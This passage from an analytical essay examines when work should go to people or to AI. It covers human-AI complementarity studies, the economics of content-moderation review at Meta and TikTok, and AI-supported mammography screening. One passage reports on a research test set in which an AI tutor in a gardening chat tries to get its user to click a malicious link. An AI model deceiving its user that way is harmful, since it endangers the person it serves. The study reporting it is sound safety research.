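*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gain would carry over to other tasks. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual searches, long reading passages, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people from Prolific supplied at least three answers per question. The researchers dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of its questions right.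 They set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%, which avoids the main weakness of the DeepMind study.

On the 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority 49.9% and the best team 69.3%. The team's gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three among the 180 factual searches and one among the 88 graduate-level science questions. On the factual searches, the task closest to DeepMind's, the gain was about the same size as before, but three questions are too few to confirm anything. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points.

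People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router could have reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence rarely identified those questions. On the deception tasks, if we pick one question the AI got right and one it got wrong, its confidence was higher on the right one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Recalibrating the confidence can't fix this, because it contains no information about which answers are right.

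As in the DeepMind study, the AI's help mainly improved people's accuracy on questions the AI already got right. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

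In a second kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts it was unsure of. This worked for some factual searches but failed on every deception case. In one, an AI tutor chatting about gardening was trying to get its user to click a malicious link. The system split the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

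### Newer models and more evenly matched people

A second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), gave people a better chance to contribute by using 3,957 questions from eight datasets on which both people and AI make many mistakes. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the majority vote was right and Sonnet was wrong.

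Part of that 12.7% is luck. On a yes-or-no question, someone who flips a coin will be right on half of the AI's mistakes, and no router could identify which half. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what people could add, and the real amount is probably lower. The choice of datasets also raises the figure, since Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which the AI was almost always right.

The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human rater. Even with the best-performing routing rule for each combination, the team scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better of its two members. With all test questions pooled, two of the rules for combining Sonnet with unaided people beat Sonnet alone by a statistically significant 0.9 points. But both rules depend on how much the human raters agree, so people have to answer before the router can decide whether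 to use their answers. The developer therefore pays even for answers the system discards. A threshold on Sonnet's confidence alone avoids this expense, but its gain of 0.7 points was not statistically significant.

The clearest gain was again on factual searches. Adding human raters to Sonnet raised accuracy on 240 questions from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2% alone and 89.6% at best with human raters. A developer using Sonnet would have gained more by switching to Gemini than by hiring raters.

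## Content moderation: too few reviewers for too many posts

The developer in the chatbot study could buy more ratings whenever it wanted. A social network can't add reviewers as easily, because they need training, and a riot or an election can multiply the number of reported posts overnight. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. TikTok's moderators in Berlin reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok's AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance*. If Facebook's reviewers worked at that speed for 22 days a month, they would see about one post in 180.

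Facebook pays its reviewers whichever posts they read, so one more review adds nothing to the wage bill. But it takes time the reviewer could have spent on another post.

### The price of a scarce review

If a company has enough staff for B reviews, it gains most by sending people the B posts on which the human's advantage is largest, leaving out any post where the advantage is negative. The rule for asking stays the same, with the shadow price, λ (the value of one more review), in place of c. The router asks when

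h(x) − a(x) > λ

and uses any remaining reviews on posts where the two sides are equal. For the queue of 1,000 posts, with a correct decision worth 5 dollars, it gives these prices:

| Reviews available | Posts sent to people | Correct decisions added | Shadow price | Shadow price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 difficult | 12.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 100 difficult, 100 harder | 30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
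| 400 or more | 100 difficult, 300 harder | 40 | 0 | 0 |

When reviewers can check only 50 posts, sending them a harder post means leaving a difficult one to the algorithm. The company gains 0.05 correct decisions on the harder post and gives up 0.25 on the difficult one, though it pays the same wages. When reviewers can check 400 or more, they have time to spare, and the router sends them the same posts as it would if reviews were free.

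Comparing the shadow price with the wage shows whether the company has too many reviewers. Suppose it employs enough people for 200 reviews, at 50 cents each. If one more review is worth 25 cents, the company is overstaffed. Halving the staff saves $50 and loses five correct decisions, worth $25. Halving it again saves another $25 but loses 12.5 correct decisions, worth $62.50. The reviewers' average accuracy can't show which cut is a mistake, because they are equally skilled before and after each one.

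When some reviews take longer than others, the ranking should use the advantage per minute. If a person adds 0.25 by reviewing a video for two minutes, the advantage is 0.125 a minute. If they add 0.05 by reviewing a short comment for ten seconds, it is 0.30 a minute, so the comment should come first.

### What waiting does to a review

A review loses value while the post waits, because the algorithm's decision stands in the meantime. Suppose people view each post evenly over four days, and the reviewers can handle 100 posts a day. If the company sends them only the 100 difficult posts, the average wait is half a day, and the reviews are worth 25 × 0.875, or about 22 correct decisions. If it sends all 400 harder and difficult posts in random order, the average wait is two days, and the reviews are worth 40 × 0.5, or 20 correct decisions, which is fewer even though the reviewers do four times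 as much work.

Putting the difficult posts first would raise the total to 27.5, but only if no more posts arrive. If a similar batch comes in every day, the difficult posts alone fill the reviewers' time.

Lykouris and Weng build a model of this problem. In each short period, at most one post arrives. The algorithm sees only the post's type, such as a video with a certain word in its caption. Posts of the same type vary in harmfulness, and only a reviewer can tell how harmful a particular post is. The platform decides whether to leave the post up, whether to queue it for review, and which queued post the reviewers should look at next. A wrong decision does damage in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the post's lifetime, ℓ, ends.

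Let r be the average damage per period under the better of the two automatic decisions, leaving the post up or taking it down. If every mistake does one unit of damage per period, r is the algorithm's error rate on that type. Reviewers in the model are always right, so r is also the human's advantage. Leaving the post to the algorithm costs rℓ over its lifetime. The proposed algorithm, called BACID, puts a post in the queue if

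βrℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of any type.

The queue length Q therefore indicates how scarce reviewers' time is as it rises and falls during the day. With four types and a longest lifetime of 400 periods, β is 0.025. If the algorithm is wrong on 40% of a type that stays up for 400 periods, a new post of that type joins the queue when four or fewer are waiting. If it is wrong on 10%, the limit is one. Whenever the reviewers are free, the system multiplies each type's queue length by its review speed and takes the oldest post from the type with the highest product.

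Platforms more often use two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts above the upper one, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng object that these thresholds don't move when the number of posts jumps or reviewers go home. The thresholds also sort posts by average harmfulness, which can waste reviews. Take a type of post that is equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good. It is borderline, but a wrong decision hardly matters, so r is only 0.05. Another type does 1 unit of good 95% of the time and 9 units of harm the other 5%. On average it is clearly worth keeping, so a threshold rule would probably never send it to a person. But its r is 0.45, so reviewing it is worth nine times as much as reviewing the first type.

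To judge BACID, Lykouris and Weng compare it with an idealised platform that has the same reviewers but, roughly speaking, no waiting. In their simplest example, one post arrives every period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average, so even the ideal platform has to leave half the posts to the algorithm. If the algorithm decides every post, the platform does at least rℓ/2 more damage per period than the ideal. If every post goes to the reviewers instead, the queue grows until posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone looks at them. The platform then does at least rℓ/6 more damage per period than the ideal, even though the reviewers work without a break.

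Both excesses grow in proportion to the lifetime. BACID's excess, for a given number of types, grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so the bound rises about tenfold if posts stay up 100 times as long. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can improve on the square root.

### Reviews as a source of labels

BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. A platform learns this from its reviewers' decisions, and it gets no label for a post that nobody reviews. The usual remedy, called optimism, is to assume that reviewing a little-known type is as valuable as the existing data allow. People then review posts of that type, and the estimate improves.

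Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which optimism fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform has labels only for text. Videos have much shorter lifetimes, so few of them join the queue. The text queue is always longer, and reviewers always take from the longer queue. Over T periods, the probability that they never see a video is at least 1 − 2/T. Without video labels, the algorithm keeps its estimate of the harm from videos at zero, leaves all of them up and is wrong 95% of the time.

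A handful of reviews could have reversed that, since removing every video would be right 95% of the time. Most of the value would come from better decisions on later videos that no person reviews. The learning version of the algorithm, OLBACID, sets aside some review capacity for this. If it is still unclear whether a type of post should stay up or come down, OLBACID gives one post of that type priority in the queue, and it never holds more than one such post at a time. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average damage from uncertainty about the types shrinks towards zero over time.

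That guarantee holds only if each type stays as harmful as it was. On a real platform, a harmless emoji can become a code for drugs within weeks. The algorithm keeps approving posts that contain it, with the same confidence as before. If no person reviews those posts, nothing in the platform's records shows that accuracy has fallen. User reports may give some warning, but buyers and sellers have no reason to report each other.

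A platform can avoid this by having people check a random sample of decisions, including those on which the algorithm is confident. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, 1,000 checks a week will measure its accuracy to within about 1.4 points in most weeks, so a fall to 92% would stand out. At 50 cents each, the checks cost $500 a week. For an algorithm that makes ten million decisions a week, that fall would mean 300,000 extra mistakes. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of posts, so a large platform can afford it even when c is above the cut-off cost and no individual post is worth a review. Monitoring each of 20 rules separately in each of 100 languages, however, would take two million checks a week.

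Missed violations are also much harder to measure than wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A random sample of 1,000 items would contain about one example. People would have to look at more than 130,000 items to find 100 examples, which would be enough to estimate the prevalence to within about a tenth of its value.

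Meta now uses AI for some of its prevalence measurement too, and says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports will reflect this. The same page shows that the measurement depends on the labeller. Measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better training and procedures for the people who label the samples. If an AI labeller learned from the same past decisions as the AI moderator, the two would probably miss some of the same violations, and measured prevalence would be too low.

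### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta at first used language models to save its reviewers' time. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes models that take a post out of the review queue when Meta is sure the post breaks no rule. This makes sense whenever reviews are scarce, and it doesn't require the company to employ fewer people.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a larger change. Over the next few years, it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors, such as those it hires through Accenture (*Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In early tests, Meta said, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The AI also works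 in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. People would still decide appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

By June, Meta had replaced about half of all requests for human review with language models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta planned to reach 90% by the end of the year. Informants told the newspaper that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality, saying that in its tests the models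 made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

Those figures amount to a modest improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break a rule and 100 don't. If "errors" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 posts that break a rule and 87 that don't. The share of removals that are correct, which Meta calls *precision*, would rise from 90% to about 92%.

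Better average accuracy doesn't justify replacing people everywhere, either. In the DeepMind study, people improved the result on the least certain sentences even though the AI was more accurate overall. If Meta's models are better than its reviewers on every group of posts that a router can identify, the company should replace the reviewers even if they work for free, and its denial about cost is irrelevant. If the models are better only on average, the remaining reviews have some value, and whether to drop them depends on their cost.

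Meta's employees describe groups of posts on which people probably do have an advantage. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November report by the Guardian's Aisha Down that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), staff told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes legitimate posts. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. In reply, Meta repeated its test results and said that users can appeal. The employees are unnamed and gave no error rates. They are well placed to see mistakes, but they see only the ones that reach them, and some may fear for their jobs.

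In June, an employee had already complained that such a fast rollout had too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta had also just told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A new model makes different mistakes, so Meta would have to measure a(x) again with new human labels. Meta trained the models on its reviewers' past decisions, and fewer reviewers will make fewer new ones.

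Outside counts are scarce. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. But the group counts only the cases it hears about, so the number would also rise if more people knew where to report a takedown. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules.

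*Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a critique by the civil-society group APC, points to the surge in hate speech on X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk cut much of its safety staff in 2022. X is a poor comparison because Musk also restored suspended accounts and loosened moderation, so the surge doesn't show what happens when AI applies unchanged rules.

### What the published error rates leave out

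Meta's precision figures are the best measured error rates available. In the third quarter of 2025, before the large change, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision therefore stayed high while the models took over half of the reviews, and it seems to have improved on Instagram. Most measures of prevalence were stable. Violent content became more common on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events, and nudity became rarer on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models.

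These figures combine decisions by the AI and by people, so we can't tell from them which caused the change. They also end in June, five months before the employees' November warnings. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content the company acted against, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Precision therefore covers only removals, and a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations.

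Even when 90% of removals are correct, many are mistakes. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. A person checking every removal would need about ten reviews to catch one mistake. At $15 an hour, a 29-second review costs 12 cents, so each mistake caught would cost about $1.20, which many users would think a fair price for getting a post back. But reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 5% of the correct removals, they would restore nearly one violating post for every two harmless ones.

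Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample. The policy pages of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* cover appeals and restored posts, but the share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose 90 of 1,000 removals are wrong. If a third of the users with a wrongful removal appeal, and one in 50 of the others do, about 62% of appeals should succeed. If only a tenth of the wronged users appeal, perhaps because the process has become harder, the figure drops to 33%, even though the moderation is just as accurate.

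To judge the change, an outsider would need the error rates of the AI and the reviewers on the same random posts, including missed violations, for each language and each rule. Someone would have to label those posts without knowing whether the AI or a reviewer had made each decision. The outsider would also need to know how long violating posts stay up before removal, since the AI's speed may matter more than its accuracy, and what Meta pays per review. Meta has published none of these figures for the new systems. The most useful figure would be how accurate the AI and the reviewers each are on the kinds of posts that went to people in 2025 and no longer do.

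### TikTok's cuts

In October 2024, as it planned job cuts in Britain, TikTok told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) that automated systems removed 80% of the violating content it took down. By the next round of British cuts, the figure had risen to 85%, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok AI Shift Puts UK Content Moderation Staff at Risk*.

This share is weak evidence about whether TikTok still needs reviewers. It leaves out violations that nobody found and doesn't show how many harmless videos the software removed. The software probably handles the easy cases, so people may have their largest advantage in the remaining 15%.

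In July 2025, TikTok announced that it would cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks job losses, records that the work would go either to AI or to outside contractors. *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (The Guardian, 2025) reported that workers went on strike. The possible use of contractors makes this a weak example of automation. If TikTok moved reviews to cheaper workers, it lowered c, and under the rule for asking, people should then review more posts. In Britain, about 400 moderators who were forming a union lost their jobs before Christmas. Some of them filed a legal claim for union-busting, according to Briefly's *TikTok sued by former workers over alleged union-busting*, while TikTok maintained that AI was the reason. Outsiders can't tell from a round of layoffs whether the algorithm had become good enough, labour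 had become cheaper elsewhere, or the company wanted to avoid a union.

### The part of the cost that reviewers bear

The moderators in the British case had to watch child abuse, executions and war, on low pay and under high pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that one TikTok moderator in Britain sued the company, alleging that stress at work led to anxiety, depression and complications in her pregnancy. A single allegation doesn't show how common such harm is, but any harm that a review does to the reviewer belongs in c, whether or not the company pays for it.

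Suppose, for illustration, that a year of moderation raises a reviewer's chance of an illness by ten percentage points, and that the illness costs $20,000 in treatment, lost work and suffering. The expected harm is $2,000 a year, or just under one cent for each of 220,000 reviews. If all the harm comes from the 2% of posts that are graphic, it adds 45 cents to the cost of reviewing each of those, nearly four times the 12-cent wage cost. The router should therefore use a higher c for graphic posts and leave more of them to the algorithm. Meta's plan to give AI the repetitive reviews of graphic content is consistent with this, particularly where the software can recognise images that people have already judged.

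Companies have little reason to count this harm, because most of it falls on the reviewers, many of whom work for contractors. So they ask people to review graphic posts too often. Companies may also undervalue the harm from wrong decisions, which falls mostly on users, and that leads them to ask for review too seldom. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because the posts that harm reviewers are often not the ones the algorithm gets wrong.

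Automation also doesn't remove all of the harm, because people still have to label graphic posts to train and check the software. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, which represents TikTok staff, told TBIJ that AI relies on the exploitation of moderators in the Global South. A company that cuts its reviewers in London and buys labels from a poorer country has moved part of the harm to people with less power to refuse the work.

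### How accurate the software has to be

A company that wants no reviewers needs software good enough for the hardest posts. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that the last gains in accuracy this requires are often too expensive. AI accuracy improves predictably with more data, larger models and more computing power, but each gain costs more than the last.

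Suppose the error rate halves each time spending rises tenfold. Cutting it from 8% to 4% raises spending from 1 unit to 10, an increase of 2.25 units per percentage point. Cutting it from 4% to 2% costs another 45 units per point, and from 2% to 1% another 900. At some stage, paying people to handle the remaining cases becomes cheaper than reducing the error rate further. Li and colleagues therefore expect partial automation to be the cheapest option for many tasks even after the technology matures.

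They estimated the size of this effect for computer vision, using data on 420 workplace tasks and a survey of 3,778 experts. A typical firm that builds its own system would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11% of the labour cost of those tasks, mostly through partial automation. That percentage rises sharply when many firms use the same system, because they can split the fixed cost of developing it. The estimates don't cover moderation or language models.

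Meta is close to the shared case, since one model can screen hundreds of billions of posts a quarter. Suppose a million dollars of extra development prevents one more mistake in every 10,000 decisions. A platform that makes ten billion decisions then pays a dollar for each mistake prevented, while a forum that makes a million decisions pays $10,000. The forum should keep its moderators or rent a model that someone else has paid to develop. For a language with few users, Meta may likewise pay more per mistake prevented by improving the model for local slang than by employing a reviewer who grew up speaking the language.

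## Medical imaging: expensive readers and costly mistakes

A radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray costs about $10, roughly 80 times as much as a content moderator's review of a post. But a missed disease can do far more damage than a post wrongly left online, so c can still be very low.

### Radiologists with and without an algorithm

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment had earlier run a similar one with professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose patients drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history, the predictions of an algorithm called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probabilities of several diseases from the image alone.

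Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each one worked in all four conditions. Most read 15 different patients' cases in each condition. Another 33 radiologists, in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the algorithm and then with it.

Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Those specialists had seen the clinical history, which CheXpert had not, so the comparison is slightly harder for the algorithm.

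The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities around the heart. The radiologists' decisions matched the standard 73.2% of the time. Given one patient with a finding and one without, CheXpert assigns the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. By that measure it beat 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have scored 88%, so the radiologists' predictions contained some information that the algorithm's lacked.

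In practice, showing radiologists CheXpert's predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, although it shrank the gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's by 18%. Radiologists did better with predictions that were confident a disease was absent and worse with uncertain ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement from the predictions to radiologists giving the algorithm too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of what they had seen in the same image.

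The predictions also did not save time. Radiologists spent 2.8 minutes per patient on average, and about 4% longer with the algorithm. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, but the speed of diagnosis and patient mortality stayed the same. Neither study gives much support for expecting AI advice to lower c by making each reading faster.

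### Ten dollars of reading time against a missed diagnosis

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the algorithm, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. Write L for the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis. For each value of CheXpert's prediction, they chose the option with the lowest total of

L × (expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

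An unnecessary follow-up counts as half a missed diagnosis, a ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' recommendations. The researchers who used the CAMELYON16 slides assumed the same ratio. The radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, roughly what the experiment paid, and the algorithm's costs nothing. The query cost, measured in missed diagnoses, is c = 10/L, where L is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis.

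They didn't know L, the cost of a missed diagnosis, so they tried values from $1 to $100,000. For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if L is less than $100. At $100, asking a radiologist costs a tenth as much as a missed diagnosis (c = 0.1), and the radiologist's advantage is that large in only a few cases. The cut-off for c stays near 0.1 whatever L is, because it depends only on how often the algorithm and the radiologist are each right. In dollars, the cut-off rises with L. If a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, a radiologist with an advantage of 0.1 is worth asking at any fee up to $1,000.

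If L is large enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm should decide the other 49% alone, however high the stakes, because radiologists do no better on those cases, not because radiologists are expensive. A radiologist who reads every case alone makes mistakes equivalent to 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. The best mix of radiologist and algorithm makes fewer mistakes and saves $4.90 per patient.

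The $4.90 saving is hard to achieve because the analysis covers one disease at a time, while a radiologist's $10 fee buys an opinion on everything visible in the image. If someone has to read the X-ray anyway to look for a broken rib or a tumour, having the algorithm check for opacity saves almost nothing. To save the fee, the algorithm has to be good enough on all the diseases. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better algorithm would probably handle more of the cases alone.

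### From two readers to one: the Swedish trial

Breast screening programmes across much of Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% turn out to be normal. The radiologists have essentially one thing to look for, so if an algorithm can replace one of the two readings, the programme saves a radiologist's time.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

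Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with no significant rise in false positives.

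Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so a more telling measure than the number detected is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

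Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, 82 compared with 93. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so "no worse" is the safer reading. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, rose significantly from 73.8% to 80.5%. But those percentages imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra cancers would have surfaced after that or not at all. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme didn't recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

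The trial removed the second reader from most images, which may cause some cancers to be missed, and gave the remaining readers marks on suspicious areas, which probably helps them find others. The totals combine these two effects, so we can't measure either one separately. We can learn even less about removing the last reader, because at least one radiologist read every image. In a statement quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers argues only that the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workload.

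### Two readers for every image: the German study

The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, collected data on 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. Software from the Berlin company Vara assessed every image, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to open it in a viewer that displayed the software's results. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women whose examinations were opened in that viewer by at least one of their two radiologists.

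The viewer tagged images as "normal" when the software found nothing suspicious. If a radiologist passed an image that the software had rated highly suspicious, a safety-net alert appeared and the radiologist had to look again.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.7. Recalls for further tests were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves 30.7 false positives per 1,000 with AI and 32.6 without. Over half of the extra cancers were at an early, non-invasive stage (ductal carcinoma in situ), and the increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

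The adjustment matters because the study did not randomise the women. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Radiologists opened the viewer more often for some kinds of examination than for others, and the researchers adjusted for this using the software's result and the pair of readers. A placebo comparison found no sign of remaining bias. Still, MASAI is the better evidence on detection and recall.

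PRAIM is particularly useful because two radiologists also read each of the 262,055 examinations (57% of the total) that the software tagged as normal, so we can count what they found. They sent 13,486 to a consensus conference, recalled 3,067 women and confirmed 45 cancers. For each cancer found, they read about 5,800 examinations and recalled about 67 women who did not have cancer.

The alerts made far better use of radiologists' attention. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11.

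Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in the AI group if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's instead of 2.5% below.

The calculation uses real outcomes, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images exactly as before. Cancer was more common among those images, at 14 in 1,000 compared with 6 in 1,000 overall. Radiologists might become more alert when they see cancer more often, or more tired when every image is difficult.

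### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for this arrangement, which it calls autonomous triage. The software reports clearly normal mammograms by itself, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara says the software is the first breast-imaging AI certified anywhere to do this. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study, PRAIM, tested a different mode. Stefan Bunk, one of PRAIM's authors, co-founded Vara.

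The table compares who reads an image that the software considers normal or low-risk.

| Arrangement | Radiologists per low-risk image | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 2 | Current practice |
| PRAIM | 2, who may see the "normal" tag | Observational study, 461,818 women |
| MASAI | 1 | Randomised trial, about 106,000 women |
| British trial | 1 | Under way, 700,000 women |
| Autonomous triage | 0 | Calculation from PRAIM data |

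The British trial described in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) is very large, but it tests software as a replacement for the second reader, so a person will still see every image.

One earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did include the algorithm alone among several arrangements it compared on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%. The result is impressive, but the interval is too wide to settle whether the last reader is worth keeping. In PRAIM, the 45 cancers that radiologists caught after the software had tagged the image as normal were 1.6% of all the cancers found, and a trial that can't exclude a 7% loss can't detect one that small. MASAI also couldn't have detected a loss of one cancer per 10,000 women.

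Vara says screening programmes will not adopt autonomous triage immediately despite its certification, and any use depends on national guidelines. The company has built a monitoring system that tracks equipment changes, cancer detection and recall at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits.

Monitoring of this kind can catch a new scanner that confuses the software. A slow rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect, as with rare violations in content moderation. Vara says its software handles over 250,000 screenings a month. If it cleared 57% of them and radiologists checked a random 5% of those, they would re-read about 7,000 screenings and find roughly one cancer a month. Even if the number of missed cancers doubled, radiologists would take many months to notice. The other signal is interval cancers, which can take up to two years to appear.

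### What the last reading is worth

Whether to read the images tagged as normal depends on how often people catch a cancer in them and how much a missed cancer costs. Suppose one reading costs $3, of which $2.34 pays for the radiologist's time and the rest is overhead. The $2.34 is based on PRAIM's average of 39 seconds for these images and the $3.60 a minute that radiologists earned in the chest X-ray experiment. Suppose also that a false recall costs $200 in tests and worry.

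A missed cancer is usually a delayed diagnosis, because symptoms or the next screening will reveal it later. If the delay raises the risk of death by one percentage point on average, and the programme values a life at $5 million, the loss L is $50,000. These values are illustrative.

To catch one cancer at PRAIM's rate, radiologists read 5,800 examinations twice. This costs about $48,000, of which $34,800 is for the 11,600 readings and $13,400 is for 67 false recalls. The catch is worth L, or $50,000, so the readings just pay for themselves, although more than 99.9% of them find no cancer. If the delay raised the risk of death by four percentage points instead of one, L would be $200,000, about four times the cost, and the readings would clearly be worthwhile. If L were $20,000, the algorithm should clear the images alone. If L were below about $13,000, the false recalls alone would cost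 more than the catch is worth.

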